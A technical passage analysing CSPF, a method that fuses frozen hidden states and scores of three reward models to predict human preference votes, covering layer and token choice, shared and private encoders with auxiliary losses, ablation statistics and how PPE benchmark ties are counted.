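| Depth | Last token: LM-Arena | PPE off6 | Last token and response mean: LM-Arena | PPE off6 | Last token and all-token mean: LM-Arena | PPE off6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.52 | 55.26 | 67.07 | 55.73 | 67.24 | 55.71 |
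| 0.375 | 67.09 | 56.84 | 67.01 | 57.15 | 67.09 | 57.11 |
| 0.5 | 67.93 | 58.56 | 67.93 | 58.52 | 67.47 | 58.38 |
| 0.625 | 68.28 | 59.83 | 68.15 | 61.34 | 67.89 | 61.23 |
| 0.75 | 67.84 | 61.04 | 67.83 | 61.41 | 67.97 | 61.52 |
| 0.875 | 67.77 | 60.58 | 67.81 | 61.47 | 67.59 | 61.70 |
| 1 (last layer) | 67.39 | 59.99 | 67.72 | 60.38 | 67.21 | 60.95 |

With the last token alone, the choice of layer changes accuracy by up to 1.8 points on LM-Arena and 5.8 on PPE off6, so layers that score similarly on LM-Arena can differ considerably on PPE. A developer who had only LM-Arena votes would choose the last token at a depth of 0.625, which has the highest LM-Arena accuracy in the table. On PPE off6 this setting scores 59.83 per cent, slightly less than the 60.24 per cent that Skywork scores as released.

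The results at a quarter of the depth are surprising, because the judge still receives the experts' final scores. It would have reached 60.24 per cent on PPE off6 by following Skywork's score alone, but it reached only 55.26, so training on LM-Arena must have taught it to override the scores with information from the early layers. The experiment does not identify this information, but early layers may mostly encode surface features such as wording and formatting, which could predict votes on LM-Arena but not elsewhere.

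A gap of 0.2 or 0.3 points between two settings in the table could be chance, because the main configuration, which uses the last token and the response mean at three-quarters of the depth, scores 67.83 and 61.41 per cent here but 68.04 and 61.67 in the main results. Selecting on LM-Arena accuracy alone would have led to a different configuration. If the PPE results influenced the choice, CSPF's PPE figures are slightly too favourable, although several nearby settings did about as well.

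### Choosing the tokens

In these models a token's hidden state depends on just that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole response. Reward models learn to concentrate their assessment of the response in that state. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, cut responses in half and used ordinary reward models' outputs at the cut to predict which full response people preferred. Seven models were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time on full responses but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time at the halfway point.

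Nikulkov tested the output of the existing head, and the hidden states may contain information that this head does not use. Averaging them over the response may therefore still help, even though most of the average comes from tokens whose outputs are close to noise. Extra training that rewarded consistent outputs raised the halfway accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 52.0 to 74.3 per cent, but it changed the whole model, so the gain doesn't show how much information was there beforehand.

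CSPF's results suggest that averaging frozen states can help. At a depth of 0.625, adding the response mean raised PPE off6 by 1.5 points and left LM-Arena accuracy almost unchanged. In the first half of the network, it made little difference on PPE.

Averaging over all tokens, including the prompt, worked about as well. The prompt comes first, so its tokens have the same hidden states whichever response follows. If the prompt has $n_x$ tokens with mean $\bar h_x$ and the response has $n_y$ tokens with mean $\bar h_y$, the overall mean is

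$$\bar h_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_x}{n_x + n_y}\,\bar h_x + \frac{n_y}{n_x + n_y}\,\bar h_y.$$

When hidden states are averaged over both the prompt and the response, a 100-token prompt makes up half of the average for a 100-token response and a quarter for a 300-token response. The average therefore contains information about response length, and a readout could learn to reward length.

*AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) compared the last token's hidden state with the mean hidden state more directly, by training otherwise identical reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both methods scored 67.3 per cent on the RM-Bench benchmark. The last token scored higher than the mean on easy pairs (93.1 against 86.0 per cent) but lower on hard ones (34.8 against 43.6 per cent).

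Miao and colleagues argue that the last token suits maths, where the final answer matters most, and that the mean suits safety, where a problem can appear anywhere in the response. The results for this model fit the pattern, although the difference on maths is only 0.6 points. But in another of their experiments, which used a 4-billion-parameter model and extra layers before the readout, the last token was better on safety and the mean was better on maths. The best choice therefore seems to depend on the layers underneath.

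AdaJudge avoids the choice by computing three summaries: the last token, the mean, and an average with learned weights for each token. A small network scores each summary separately, and a router weights the scores according to the prompt and response. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 71.1 per cent on RM-Bench and 43.0 per cent on hard pairs, where it did no better than the plain mean. Miao and colleagues also trained the underlying model, which could learn to move information to where the readout would use it. A frozen expert cannot adapt this way, so the readout matters more for CSPF.

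### Where the gain on LM-Arena comes from

CSPF scores 7.6 points higher than the released Skywork model, and training an adapter on Skywork alone accounts for 6.4 of those points.

| Method | Experts | Trained on LM-Arena votes | LM-Arena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork as released | 1 | nothing | 60.43 |
| Skywork with LoRA | 1 | small additions to its attention layers, and its head | 66.26 |
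| Skywork adapter | 1 | readout of frozen hidden state and score | 66.84 |
| CSPF without scores | 3 | readout of frozen hidden states | 67.90 |
| CSPF | 3 | readout of frozen hidden states and scores | 68.04 |

LoRA adapts a model by training small matrices added to its existing layers. Here it trained 15.34 million parameters, close to CSPF's 17.45 million. The adapter scored 0.6 points higher than LoRA even though it left Skywork unchanged, but the difference may not be real because the LoRA figure comes from a single training run and the adapter's is a mean of six. On LM-Arena, at least, freezing the expert seems to hurt performance little, if at all.

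The scores add very little once the judge has the hidden states, since removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points. The extra experts seem to help a little, since three did better than one when the pool size changed but CSPF's structure did not.

CSPF's 11.46-point lead over LSC combines the benefit of hidden states with that of learning from votes. A combiner trained on the same votes but given only the three final scores should reach at least about 60.43 per cent, because it could use Skywork's score alone. At most about 7.6 points of the lead would then be due to the hidden states.

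### Probes and steering in other models

Three other methods use a model's internal activations, but differ in what they train and in whether their baselines were trained on the same labels.

| Method | Frozen model | What the labels determine | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Baseline learned from the same labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPF | three reward models | projections, fusion and head | 68.04 on LM-Arena | 60.43, Skywork as released | no |
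| *JudgeBreak* | Qwen3-32B | layer and probe | 78.1, mean of 95 settings | 70.1, best reward model or zero-shot judge | no |
| AdaJudge | none | model, extra layers, router and heads | 71.1 on RM-Bench | 67.3, last token or mean | yes |
| Activation Reward Models | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | inserted activations | 77.24 on RewardBench | 71.97, same model without examples | no |

*JudgeBreak* is a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings that include creative writing, summarisation and safety. The paper trains probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model, and uses cross-validation to choose the layer for each setting. The probes averaged 78.1 per cent, compared with 70.1 for the best reward model or for GPT-5.4 judging without examples. They came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so large leads in some settings probably account for much of the difference.

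The largest gap was on creative writing annotated by experts, where the probes were right 96 per cent of the time on individual aspects of quality and the reward models only 11 to 15 per cent. Reversing the reward models' verdicts would make them right 85 to 89 per cent of the time, and a trained combiner could learn to do this from the final scores. So most of this 80-point gap comes from having labels that show which direction is better, and perhaps 10 points come from the hidden states.

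Choosing the layer improved the probes' accuracy by 8 points on average, far more than it changed CSPF's accuracy on LM-Arena. A linear probe needs the information to be in a simple form in a single layer, while CSPF has a larger trained network and also uses the final scores. The best layers for the probes also differed between model architectures, which is another reason to doubt that one relative depth suits all of CSPF's experts. Hidden states did not help when people disagreed. On creativity labels from Chatbot Arena, no method did better than 57 per cent.

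*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs far fewer labels and trains no readout. A language model reads a few labelled examples, and the method averages the activations of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It then uses a search to select the heads most useful for judging. When the model evaluates a new response, the method inserts the averages at those heads and takes the probability of the answer "Yes" as the reward.

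On RewardBench, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 71.97 per cent to 76.06 per cent with 12 examples and 77.24 per cent with 130. LoRA training on 130 examples reached only 73.56 per cent. A few examples can therefore be enough when the model already judges fairly well and mainly needs the judging criteria.

The largest gain is harder to interpret. On a test in which the researchers had lengthened the wrong answers, accuracy rose from 1.41 to 78.37 per cent with 80 examples. The wrong answers in those examples were also longer, so the model could have improved simply by learning to prefer shorter answers.

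The researchers expect the method to work best on well-defined tasks such as safety, where a few examples can convey the criterion. On RewardBench's harder chat prompts, accuracy fell from 58.59 per cent without examples to 57.06 per cent with 130. Broad human preferences probably resemble those prompts more than they resemble safety rules, so a judge like CSPF is likely to need many more votes.

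## Splitting shared from private representations

CSPF turns each expert's projected vector into two vectors, a shared representation and a private one, before fusing them. The shared representation should match those of the other experts, and the private one should keep what is specific to that expert. Zhang and colleagues consider this split the main reason CSPF does better than a simpler fusion of the same hidden states. The difference is about half a point on PPE off6, which is similar to the variation between runs of the simpler version with different random seeds.

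### From two views to two domains

Researchers were separating shared from private information before reward models existed. In 1936 the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis. It takes two sets of measurements of the same things and computes a weighted sum of each set, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Suppose the measurements come from video and sound recordings of the same speakers. Traffic noise on the sound recording has no counterpart in the video, so including it would lower the correlation. The method therefore keeps what the two recordings share. Later methods replaced the weighted sums with neural networks, and some also gave each recording's remaining information a separate representation.

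*Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to training a classifier on labelled images of one kind, such as handwritten digits on a plain background, and using it on unlabelled images of another kind, such as the same digits on photographic backgrounds. The network has one shared encoder for both kinds of image and a private encoder for each kind. The classifier's only input is the shared encoder's output.

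The network has three losses besides the classification loss. A similarity loss makes the shared outputs for the two kinds of image hard to tell apart. A difference loss penalises overlap between the shared and private outputs for the same images. A reconstruction loss trains a decoder to rebuild each image from both outputs together, which discourages the private encoder from producing useless output. On the digits with photographic backgrounds, the best version reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 for an earlier method that used the same similarity loss without private encoders. Removing the difference loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.0 points on the four tasks tested.

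CSPF arranges its encoders the same way, but its head uses the private vectors as evidence about the response, whereas Bousmalis and colleagues used them to keep backgrounds and image noise away from the classifier. CSPF's experts also all receive the same responses, so training can compare their vectors one response at a time. The two kinds of image in the earlier work were not paired, so the similarity loss could only compare them as groups.

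### Shared does not mean correct

If $z_k(x,y)$ is expert $k$'s projected vector for response $y$ to prompt $x$, CSPF computes

$$c_k(x,y) = E_s\big(z_k(x,y)\big), \qquad p_k(x,y) = E_{p,k}\big(z_k(x,y)\big).$$

CSPF computes the shared representation $c_k$ with an encoder $E_s$ that all experts use, and the private representation $p_k$ with an encoder $E_{p,k}$ that only expert $k$ uses. Whether $c_k$ captures information common to the experts, and $p_k$ information specific to expert $k$, depends on training.

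Even a perfect split would not separate good information from bad. Suppose someone asks for a faster way to clean a bathroom. A long, well-organised response recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner, which releases toxic gas, and a short response recommends bleach alone. If the hidden states of all three experts encode length but only ArmoRM's encode the danger, length is shared information and the danger is private. Experts that reward length share a bias, and a judge that relied only on shared information would pick the dangerous response.

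Agreement between experts can thus reflect a common error, and a private signal can be either a valuable warning or one expert's quirk. CSPF therefore has good reason to keep both kinds of vector and let human votes determine how the head uses them. But the judge can only learn from the votes what voters noticed. If most voters on LM-Arena missed the danger and preferred the longer response, the judge would learn to ignore ArmoRM's warning.

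### From two vectors per expert to one reward

For the main configuration, with Skywork (S), OffsetBias (O) and ArmoRM (A), CSPF arranges the six vectors in a fixed order:

$$X = [\,c_S,\ p_S,\ c_O,\ p_O,\ c_A,\ p_A\,].$$

Zhang and colleagues call these vectors tokens, although they do not stand for words. A fusion module $\mathcal{F}$ processes the sequence, and CSPF joins its outputs end to end into one long vector $v$. The head $g$ then computes the reward from this vector and the three normalised scores:

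$$v = \text{vec}\big(\mathcal{F}(X)\big), \qquad r = g\big([\,v;\ \tilde s_S;\ \tilde s_O;\ \tilde s_A\,]\big).$$

The equations specify only the fusion module's inputs and outputs, so the module could be an attention layer or an ordinary network. Either way, CSPF does not average the three shared vectors. If the shared vectors matched exactly, the sequence would contain the same vector three times, and only the private vectors and the scores could carry differences between the experts to the head.

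Using one encoder for all experts does not by itself make the shared vectors agree, because the experts' projections may not line up. Nor does CSPF remove the shared information before computing the private vectors, since both encoders receive the whole of $z_k$. CSPF therefore adds two auxiliary losses to the Bradley-Terry loss to encourage the split:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BT} + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Barlow}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SupCon}}.$$

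### Making the shared vectors agree

The loss for the shared vectors comes from *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021), a method for training an image network without labels. The method distorts each image in two ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and runs both versions through the same network. It then computes the correlation, across a batch of images, between each output feature for one version and each output feature for the other. The loss is lowest when each feature correlates perfectly with its counterpart and not at all with the other features.

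CSPF uses two experts' vectors for the same response in place of two distorted versions of an image. Let $R_{ij}$ be the correlation, across a batch, between feature $i$ of one expert's shared vector and feature $j$ of another's. With $d$ features, the loss for one pair of experts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Barlow}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (1 - R_{ii})^2 + \frac{\beta}{d^2}\sum_{i \neq j} R_{ij}^2, \qquad \beta = 0.005.$$

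CSPF computes it separately for the preferred and the rejected responses and averages the results over all pairs of experts. For example, suppose the shared vectors have two features, and Skywork and OffsetBias have the correlations

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The experts nearly agree on the first feature and agree less on the second. The diagonal part of the loss is $(0.1^2 + 0.4^2)/2$, or 0.085. The off-diagonal part is $0.005 \times (0.3^2 + 0.2^2)/4$, or 0.00016. Training can therefore lower this loss mainly by raising the second feature's diagonal entry from 0.6 toward 1.

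The off-diagonal part is meant to stop several features from encoding the same thing, but in CSPF it has very little effect on the total. Zbontar and colleagues used the same factor of 0.005 but summed the squared terms, whereas CSPF averages them. Suppose all the features were copies of a single one, such as response length, and the two vectors matched perfectly. In the original version, with 8,192 features, the loss would be about 41 times as high as with no correlations at all. In CSPF it would be about one two-hundredth as high, and after the weight of 0.001 it would add 0.000005 to the total.

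In the original experiments, removing the off-diagonal part lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, from 71.4 to 57.3 per cent. CSPF is less prone to this problem because human votes also train its shared vectors. If several features help predict the votes, the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the encoder to keep them distinct.

Another weakness is that correlations computed across different prompts can reflect topic rather than quality. A feature that is high for maths prompts and low for poems could correlate perfectly between experts, but it would be the same for both responses to a prompt, so by itself it could not help the judge choose between them. Developers could cancel out such features by correlating the differences between the two responses' vectors.

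The loss also has no separate category for information shared by only some of the experts. OffsetBias and ArmoRM, which share a Llama 3 base, may encode something that Skywork does not. A feature carrying that information would correlate perfectly for one pair of experts and not at all for the other two pairs. Its diagonal terms would average 0.67, compared with 0 for information that all three encode. Training therefore favours information common to the whole pool, and information that only two experts share would have to appear in both of their private vectors.

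### Grouping the private vectors by expert

For the private vectors, CSPF uses the supervised contrastive loss, which Prannay Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020. In image classification, this loss pulls together the vectors of images with the same label, such as "dog", and pushes them away from the vectors of other images. In CSPF the label is the expert that a private vector comes from. For a private vector $q_u$, with $P(u)$ the set of other vectors from the same expert, the loss is

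$$\ell_u = -\frac{1}{|P(u)|}\sum_{j \in P(u)} \log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q_u, q_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{a \neq u} e^{\text{sim}(q_u, q_a)/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1,$$

where $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity. The full loss is the average over all private vectors in the batch.

Suppose a small batch contains two private vectors from Skywork and two from OffsetBias. The first Skywork vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the second, and 0.6 and 0.5 to the OffsetBias vectors. Dividing these by 0.1 and taking exponentials gives 2,981, 403 and 148. The second Skywork vector accounts for 84 per cent of the total, so the loss is $-\log 0.84$, or 0.17. If all three similarities were 0.8, its share would be a third and the loss would be 1.10.

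This calculation doesn't depend on whether the vectors describe the responses. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the loss reaches its minimum only when all examples with the same label have the same vector and the vectors for different labels are evenly spaced. With three experts, the vectors would point in three fixed directions, 120 degrees apart. The proof assumes a sufficiently flexible encoder and equal numbers of examples per label. CSPF meets the second condition because every response has one private vector from each expert.

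A private encoder can produce such a fixed signature by returning the same vector for every input. The signature would identify the expert perfectly, but it would be the same for the eulogy with the clocks as for the plain one, so the judge would have to choose between them using only the shared vectors and the scores.

Real training can come close to this minimum. When Graf and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten categories, the loss ended at 824.73, just above the theoretical minimum of 824.49. But *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that a network can minimise the loss on its training examples and still give varied vectors to new examples of the same class. An encoder that always returns its signature would still return it for new responses.

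The private vectors can also contain a great deal of information about the response while the loss is almost at its minimum. Suppose each of Skywork's private vectors is the sum of a fixed signature of length 10 and a perpendicular part of length 1 that varies with the response. The similarity between any two of these vectors is then at least $(100-1)/(100+1)$, or 0.98. The variation barely affects the loss, but the fusion module can still use it. The contrastive loss therefore neither requires the private vectors to contain information about the response nor does much to prevent it, so their content depends mostly on the votes.

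Adding a self-supervised loss to the supervised one could make a collapse less likely. The self-supervised loss pulls together only vectors for altered versions of the same image and pushes all others apart. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows how the weights in a weighted sum of the two losses affect the variation left within each class. Networks with a balance of variation within and between classes did better on new tasks.

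CSPF could use the same approach by computing each private vector twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and training the two versions to match each other but not the vectors for other responses. This would make the private vectors differ between responses, but the differences could reflect wording or topic without helping the judge predict preferences.

### The weight of the auxiliary losses

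At the start of training, both auxiliary losses are much smaller than the Bradley-Terry loss. When the rewards for the two responses are equal, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the experts' shared features are uncorrelated, the Barlow loss is about 1, or 0.001 after weighting.

A batch of 128 pairs contains 256 responses, which give 768 private vectors from three experts. If these vectors are all equally similar, the contrastive loss is $\log 767$, or 6.64, and its weighted value is about 0.0007. Grouping the vectors perfectly by expert reduces the loss to its minimum of about $\log 255$, or 5.54, because each vector still has 255 equally similar others from the same expert. This would lower the total loss by only 0.00011.

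| Loss | Value at the start | Weighted value | Largest possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.693 | 0.693 | depends on the votes |
| Barlow | about 1 | 0.001 | about 0.001 |
| Supervised contrastive | 6.64 | 0.0007 | 0.00011 |

By comparison, raising the predicted probability of the actual votes from 50 to 50.05 per cent also lowers the total loss by 0.001. So if a feature helped predict votes even slightly, the Bradley-Terry loss could easily outweigh a preference for agreement between the experts.

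These are loss values, but training follows the gradients, which measure how much each loss changes when a parameter changes. A small loss can still matter for parameters that barely affect the predicted votes. For example, many shared encoders might predict the votes equally well, and the Barlow loss could then favour one in which the experts agree. Measuring the gradients from each loss during training would show whether this happens.

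### When such a split is recoverable

Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, worked out conditions under which a method of this kind finds the true shared and private information. They assume that two views $x^{(1)}$ and $x^{(2)}$ arise from shared information $u$ and private information $w^{(1)}$ and $w^{(2)}$:

$$x^{(1)} = g_1\big(u, w^{(1)}\big), \qquad x^{(2)} = g_2\big(u, w^{(2)}\big).$$

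The functions $g_1$ and $g_2$ are unknown but must be smooth and invertible, so that each view retains everything that went into it. The three sources of information must also be independent. *Revisiting Deep Generalized Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023), which builds on this work, notes that the result applies when the numbers of shared and private dimensions are known.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, if the encoders lose no information and their shared outputs match perfectly across the two views, those outputs contain all of $u$ and nothing else, although possibly in a different form. They cannot contain private information because it varies independently between the views and would break the match.

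This is not enough to isolate the private information. If $u$ is 2 and $w^{(1)}$ is 3, an encoder could return 2 as its shared output and the sum, 5, as its private output. The shared outputs would still match, and the encoder would have lost no information, since subtracting 2 from 5 recovers the 3. But the private output would also depend on the shared information. Lyu and colleagues prove that requiring each encoder's shared and private outputs to be independent rules this out.

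Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. If a shared feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a private feature is its square, their correlation is zero even though the shared feature determines the private one. The difference loss in *Domain Separation Networks* can miss such a connection, and *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that this loss may be too weak to separate the representations. The off-diagonal part of the Barlow loss has a similar limit because it removes only pairwise correlations, as *Beyond Pairwise Correlations* (2024) explains.

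To enforce independence, Lyu and colleagues train additional networks to find functions of the shared and private outputs that correlate with each other, then train the encoders to keep even the strongest correlation small. In one test, they used two sets of car images, taken from low and high camera angles. The type of car was the shared information and the direction it faced was the private information. They combined the shared output for one image with the private output for another to generate a new image. With the independence term, the new image showed the first car from the same height as before, facing in the second car's direction. Without it, the private output sometimes also carried over the type of car or the camera height.

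CSPF falls short of these conditions in several ways:

| Condition for recovering both parts | CSPF |
|---|---|
| Shared and private information are independent | Doubtful, because both may reflect the quality of the same response |
| Each view retains all the information | The experts' hidden states may omit some of it |
| The encoders lose no information | No reconstruction loss encourages this |
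| The shared outputs match exactly | A loss with a weight of 0.001 encourages a match |
| Each encoder's shared and private outputs are independent | No loss encourages this |

CSPF's losses would even allow each private vector to contain a complete copy of the expert's shared vector. The contrastive loss separates the private vectors of different experts from each other, but not from the shared vectors. In the example with the fixed signature, the copy could replace the response-specific part, which hardly affected the contrastive loss.

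More data alone would not solve this. Lyu and colleagues also derive a bound on how strongly private information can affect the shared output when samples are limited. Even with suitable encoders, halving the bound takes about eight times as many samples, and the result still depends on the other conditions.

CSPF does not need to recover the true split to predict preferences well. Its head takes both vectors as input, so it can use information about the danger in the bathroom example whichever vector contains it. The classifier in *Domain Separation Networks* took only the shared output, so any background noise there could affect its decision directly. This may be one reason removing the difference loss clearly hurt performance there, while the auxiliary losses made little difference to CSPF's accuracy.

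### What the ablation shows

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of CSPF by training versions without them, each with three random seeds. The version without the encoders passes the hidden representations directly to a fusion head. The next version adds the encoders, and the one after that also adds the Barlow loss. The table gives each version's mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent.

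| Version | LM-Arena | PPE off6 | PPE non-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared and private encoders | 67.95 ± 0.32 | 61.11 ± 0.66 | 68.73 ± 0.69 |
| Encoders, no auxiliary losses | 68.03 ± 0.30 | 61.53 ± 0.24 | 69.03 ± 0.28 |
| Encoders and Barlow loss | 68.01 ± 0.26 | 61.62 ± 0.24 | 69.12 ± 0.20 |
| Full CSPF | 68.04 ± 0.13 | 61.67 ± 0.19 | 69.17 ± 0.13 |
| Full CSPF without the experts' scores | 67.90 ± 0.17 | 61.37 ± 0.28 | 68.92 ± 0.59 |

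On LM-Arena the full version scored only 0.09 points higher than the version without encoders, well within the variation between seeds. On PPE off6 it gained 0.56 points, of which 0.42 came with the encoders, 0.09 with the Barlow loss and 0.05 with the contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoders are the main source of better transfer to new data and that the auxiliary losses bring smaller but consistent gains. They also cite the lower standard deviations as evidence of more stable training.

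The benefit of using several experts may depend a good deal on the encoders. Without them, fusing three experts scored 61.11 per cent on PPE off6, about the same as the adapter's 61.17 per cent with Skywork alone. Three experts therefore beat one on this measure only when CSPF had the encoders, although the adapter also trained for fewer epochs.

Three runs are too few to establish gains this small. The 0.42-point gain from the encoders has a standard error of about 0.41, and the 0.14-point gain from both auxiliary losses together has a standard error of about 0.18. A single poor run could also explain most of the 0.42 points. For instance, runs of 61.49, 61.49 and 60.35 per cent would produce the 61.11 ± 0.66 reported without the encoders. The two better runs would then be only 0.04 points below the mean with the encoders.

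The evidence for greater stability is suggestive but weak. The standard deviation on PPE off6 fell from 0.66 to 0.24 when Zhang and colleagues added the encoders. If both versions were equally variable and their results followed a normal distribution, three runs of each would produce a ratio this large, in either direction, about 23 per cent of the time. For the full version, with a standard deviation of 0.19, the figure is 15 per cent. The standard deviation never rose on any of the three measures as the team added parts, but the two PPE measures use overlapping data, so they are not independent confirmation.

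More runs would settle much of this, and they would take little compute because only the small fusion module needs training. If the reported means and standard deviations are about right, roughly 22 runs of each version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain from the encoders at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the gain from the two auxiliary losses would take about 37 of each.

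Even a reliable gain would not show that separating shared from private information caused it. Three-quarters of the improvement on PPE off6 appeared before either auxiliary loss was in use, when nothing specifically trained the shared vectors to agree or the private vectors to differ. The encoders also add layers, which could help by themselves. A better comparison would replace the shared encoder with three separate ones, giving each expert two encoders of its own, and keep the number of trainable parameters about the same. If this version did equally well, sharing an encoder would not be the reason for the gain.

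### Looking inside the two parts

A probe trained to predict an expert's shared vector from its private one would test whether the encoders have separated the two. If the probe succeeds on new responses, the two vectors contain overlapping information. The probe should be able to detect nonlinear relationships, because a linear probe would miss the example with the squared feature. Predicting which expert produced a private vector would reveal little, because a fixed signature for each expert is enough for a perfect result.

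Other probes could test for length, formatting and the topic of the prompt. If the shared vectors predicted the topic well but could not predict which of two responses to the same prompt was longer or more accurate, the information the experts share would be mainly about the prompt. Training separate probes on the shared and private vectors to predict human votes would show how much information about preferences each part contains.

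A probe can find information that the judge never uses, so researchers would also need to change the vectors and observe the verdicts. One test would replace each expert's private vector with that expert's average over the training responses, which would keep what identifies the expert and remove everything specific to the response. If accuracy on new pairs stayed the same, the private vectors would be contributing little more than a constant. Another test would replace Skywork's shared vector with OffsetBias's shared vector for the same response. If the two held the same information in the same form, few verdicts would change.

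Zhang and colleagues' Shapley analysis cannot resolve these questions, because it treats each expert's shared vector, private vector and score as one group. Separating these components would give nine groups and require 512 combinations per response instead of eight, which is still feasible for a module of this size. Applying this finer analysis to the difference between two rewards could show whether ArmoRM changed a verdict through information that only ArmoRM encoded or through information that Skywork also encoded.

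## Evidence beyond the training distribution

The encoders in CSPF made almost no difference on LM-Arena, so the evidence for them comes mainly from PPE. Zhang and colleagues use PPE to test whether CSPF works on data unlike its training data. The value of that test depends on how PPE differs from the LM-Arena votes.

### What can change between training and use

A vote depends on the prompt, the models that wrote the two responses, the voter, and what the voter means by "better". A judge trained on website visitors' votes on eulogies may later have to compare wedding speeches, or eulogies from a newer model with smoother but vaguer prose. Funeral directors may replace the visitors as voters, and they may be told to pick the eulogy with the fewest factual errors instead of the one they like best.

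New prompts and new models change the judge's inputs, but a judge that had fully learned the visitors' preferences would still give the right verdicts. New voters, or a new meaning of "better", can reverse the right verdict on the same pair. If 60 per cent of visitors prefer the eulogy with the clocks but 70 per cent of funeral directors prefer the plain one, a judge that picks the eulogy with the clocks agrees with 60 per cent of the visitors' votes and 30 per cent of the directors'. The judge would need votes from funeral directors to learn their preference, because a closer analysis of the eulogies would not reveal it.

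### What PPE contains

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built PPE's human-preference set from Chatbot Arena (later LM-Arena). They sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 chosen models appeared equally often, removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and then drew 16,038 pairs at random from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, who cast an average of about 2.6 each. English accounts for 55 per cent of the prompts, and Chinese and Russian for about 11 per cent each.

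The 20 models date from March 2023 to mid-2024 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Frick and colleagues preferred models already trained on human feedback because they expected those models' responses to be harder for reward models to judge.

| What can change | PPE compared with CSPF's training votes |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Separate sample from the same site |
| Models that wrote the responses | 20 models from 2023 and 2024; overlap with the training models unknown |
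| People who vote | Visitors to the same site |
| Meaning of "better" | Same: the visitor's own preference |

Zhang and colleagues kept PPE out of CSPF's training and the statistics that standardise the experts' scores. PPE is therefore a held-out set of votes, but it does not test CSPF on a new population of judges. The paper does not give the dates of the LM-Arena votes or name the models in them. If the votes come from 2025, PPE tests whether CSPF can judge older models, but if they come from 2023 or 2024, the two sets may share many models.

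The released experts' results suggest that the two datasets differ considerably. Skywork agrees with 60.43 per cent of the LM-Arena votes but 67.59 per cent of PPE's votes that picked a winner. The corresponding figures are 48.62 and 59.17 per cent for OffsetBias, and 54.59 and 59.11 per cent for ArmoRM. Two random samples of the same votes would have given similar figures. The difference could come from the prompts, the models, or the way Zhang and colleagues cleaned the LM-Arena data.

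PPE off6 averages accuracy over hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths, and pairs with similar responses. These groups overlap, so a hard coding prompt with detailed instructions can count several times. The groups are weighted equally, so each of the 2,564 maths prompts has about twice the influence of each of the 5,195 hard prompts. Coding and maths, where many answers are checkable, make up a third of the average. No group covers creative writing, so PPE off6 provides little evidence about eulogies.

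Frick and colleagues also report accuracy on pairs in which the shorter response won, a group that PPE off6 leaves out. Their baseline that favours longer responses matches 59.81 per cent of the votes overall, slightly more than OffsetBias, but only 6.10 per cent in this group. CSPF's accuracy on the same group would help to show whether it learned to reward length from the LM-Arena votes.

### How ties affect the main figure

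On new data from PPE, CSPF scores 69.17 per cent on non-tie pairs, slightly above its 68.04 per cent on LM-Arena. Its score on PPE off6 is 61.67 per cent, an apparent loss of more than 6 points from LM-Arena.

| Judge | LM-Arena (%) | PPE off6 (%) | PPE non-tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork as released | 60.43 | 60.24 | 67.59 |
| Skywork with LoRA | 66.26 | 59.76 | 67.02 |
| Skywork adapter | 66.84 | 61.17 | 68.78 |
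| CSPF | 68.04 | 61.67 | 69.17 |

Frick and colleagues exclude ties from their accuracy calculations. Zhang and colleagues exclude them from the non-tie figure but don't explain how they treat ties in PPE off6. Their results for OffsetBias suggest that they include them there. OffsetBias scores between 54.41 and 57.00 per cent on the six groups in Zhang and colleagues' results, but between 58.58 and 60.22 per cent on the same groups in Frick and colleagues' tables.

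The reported figures allow a guess at the rule. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties and each tie earns half credit, a judge with non-tie accuracy $a$ scores

$$a_{\text{all}} = (1-t)\,a + \frac{t}{2}.$$

With $t = 0.41$, this formula predicts PPE off6 to within 0.4 points for CSPF, the two Skywork variants, the three released experts and the two score-level baselines. A tie share of 41 per cent is close to the 30 to 40 per cent that Tang and colleagues found in other arena data. Labelling a random side of each tie as the winner would give about the same result. Counting ties as errors does not fit, because a tie share that matched CSPF's score under that rule would predict 52.8 per cent for OffsetBias, which is 3 points too low.

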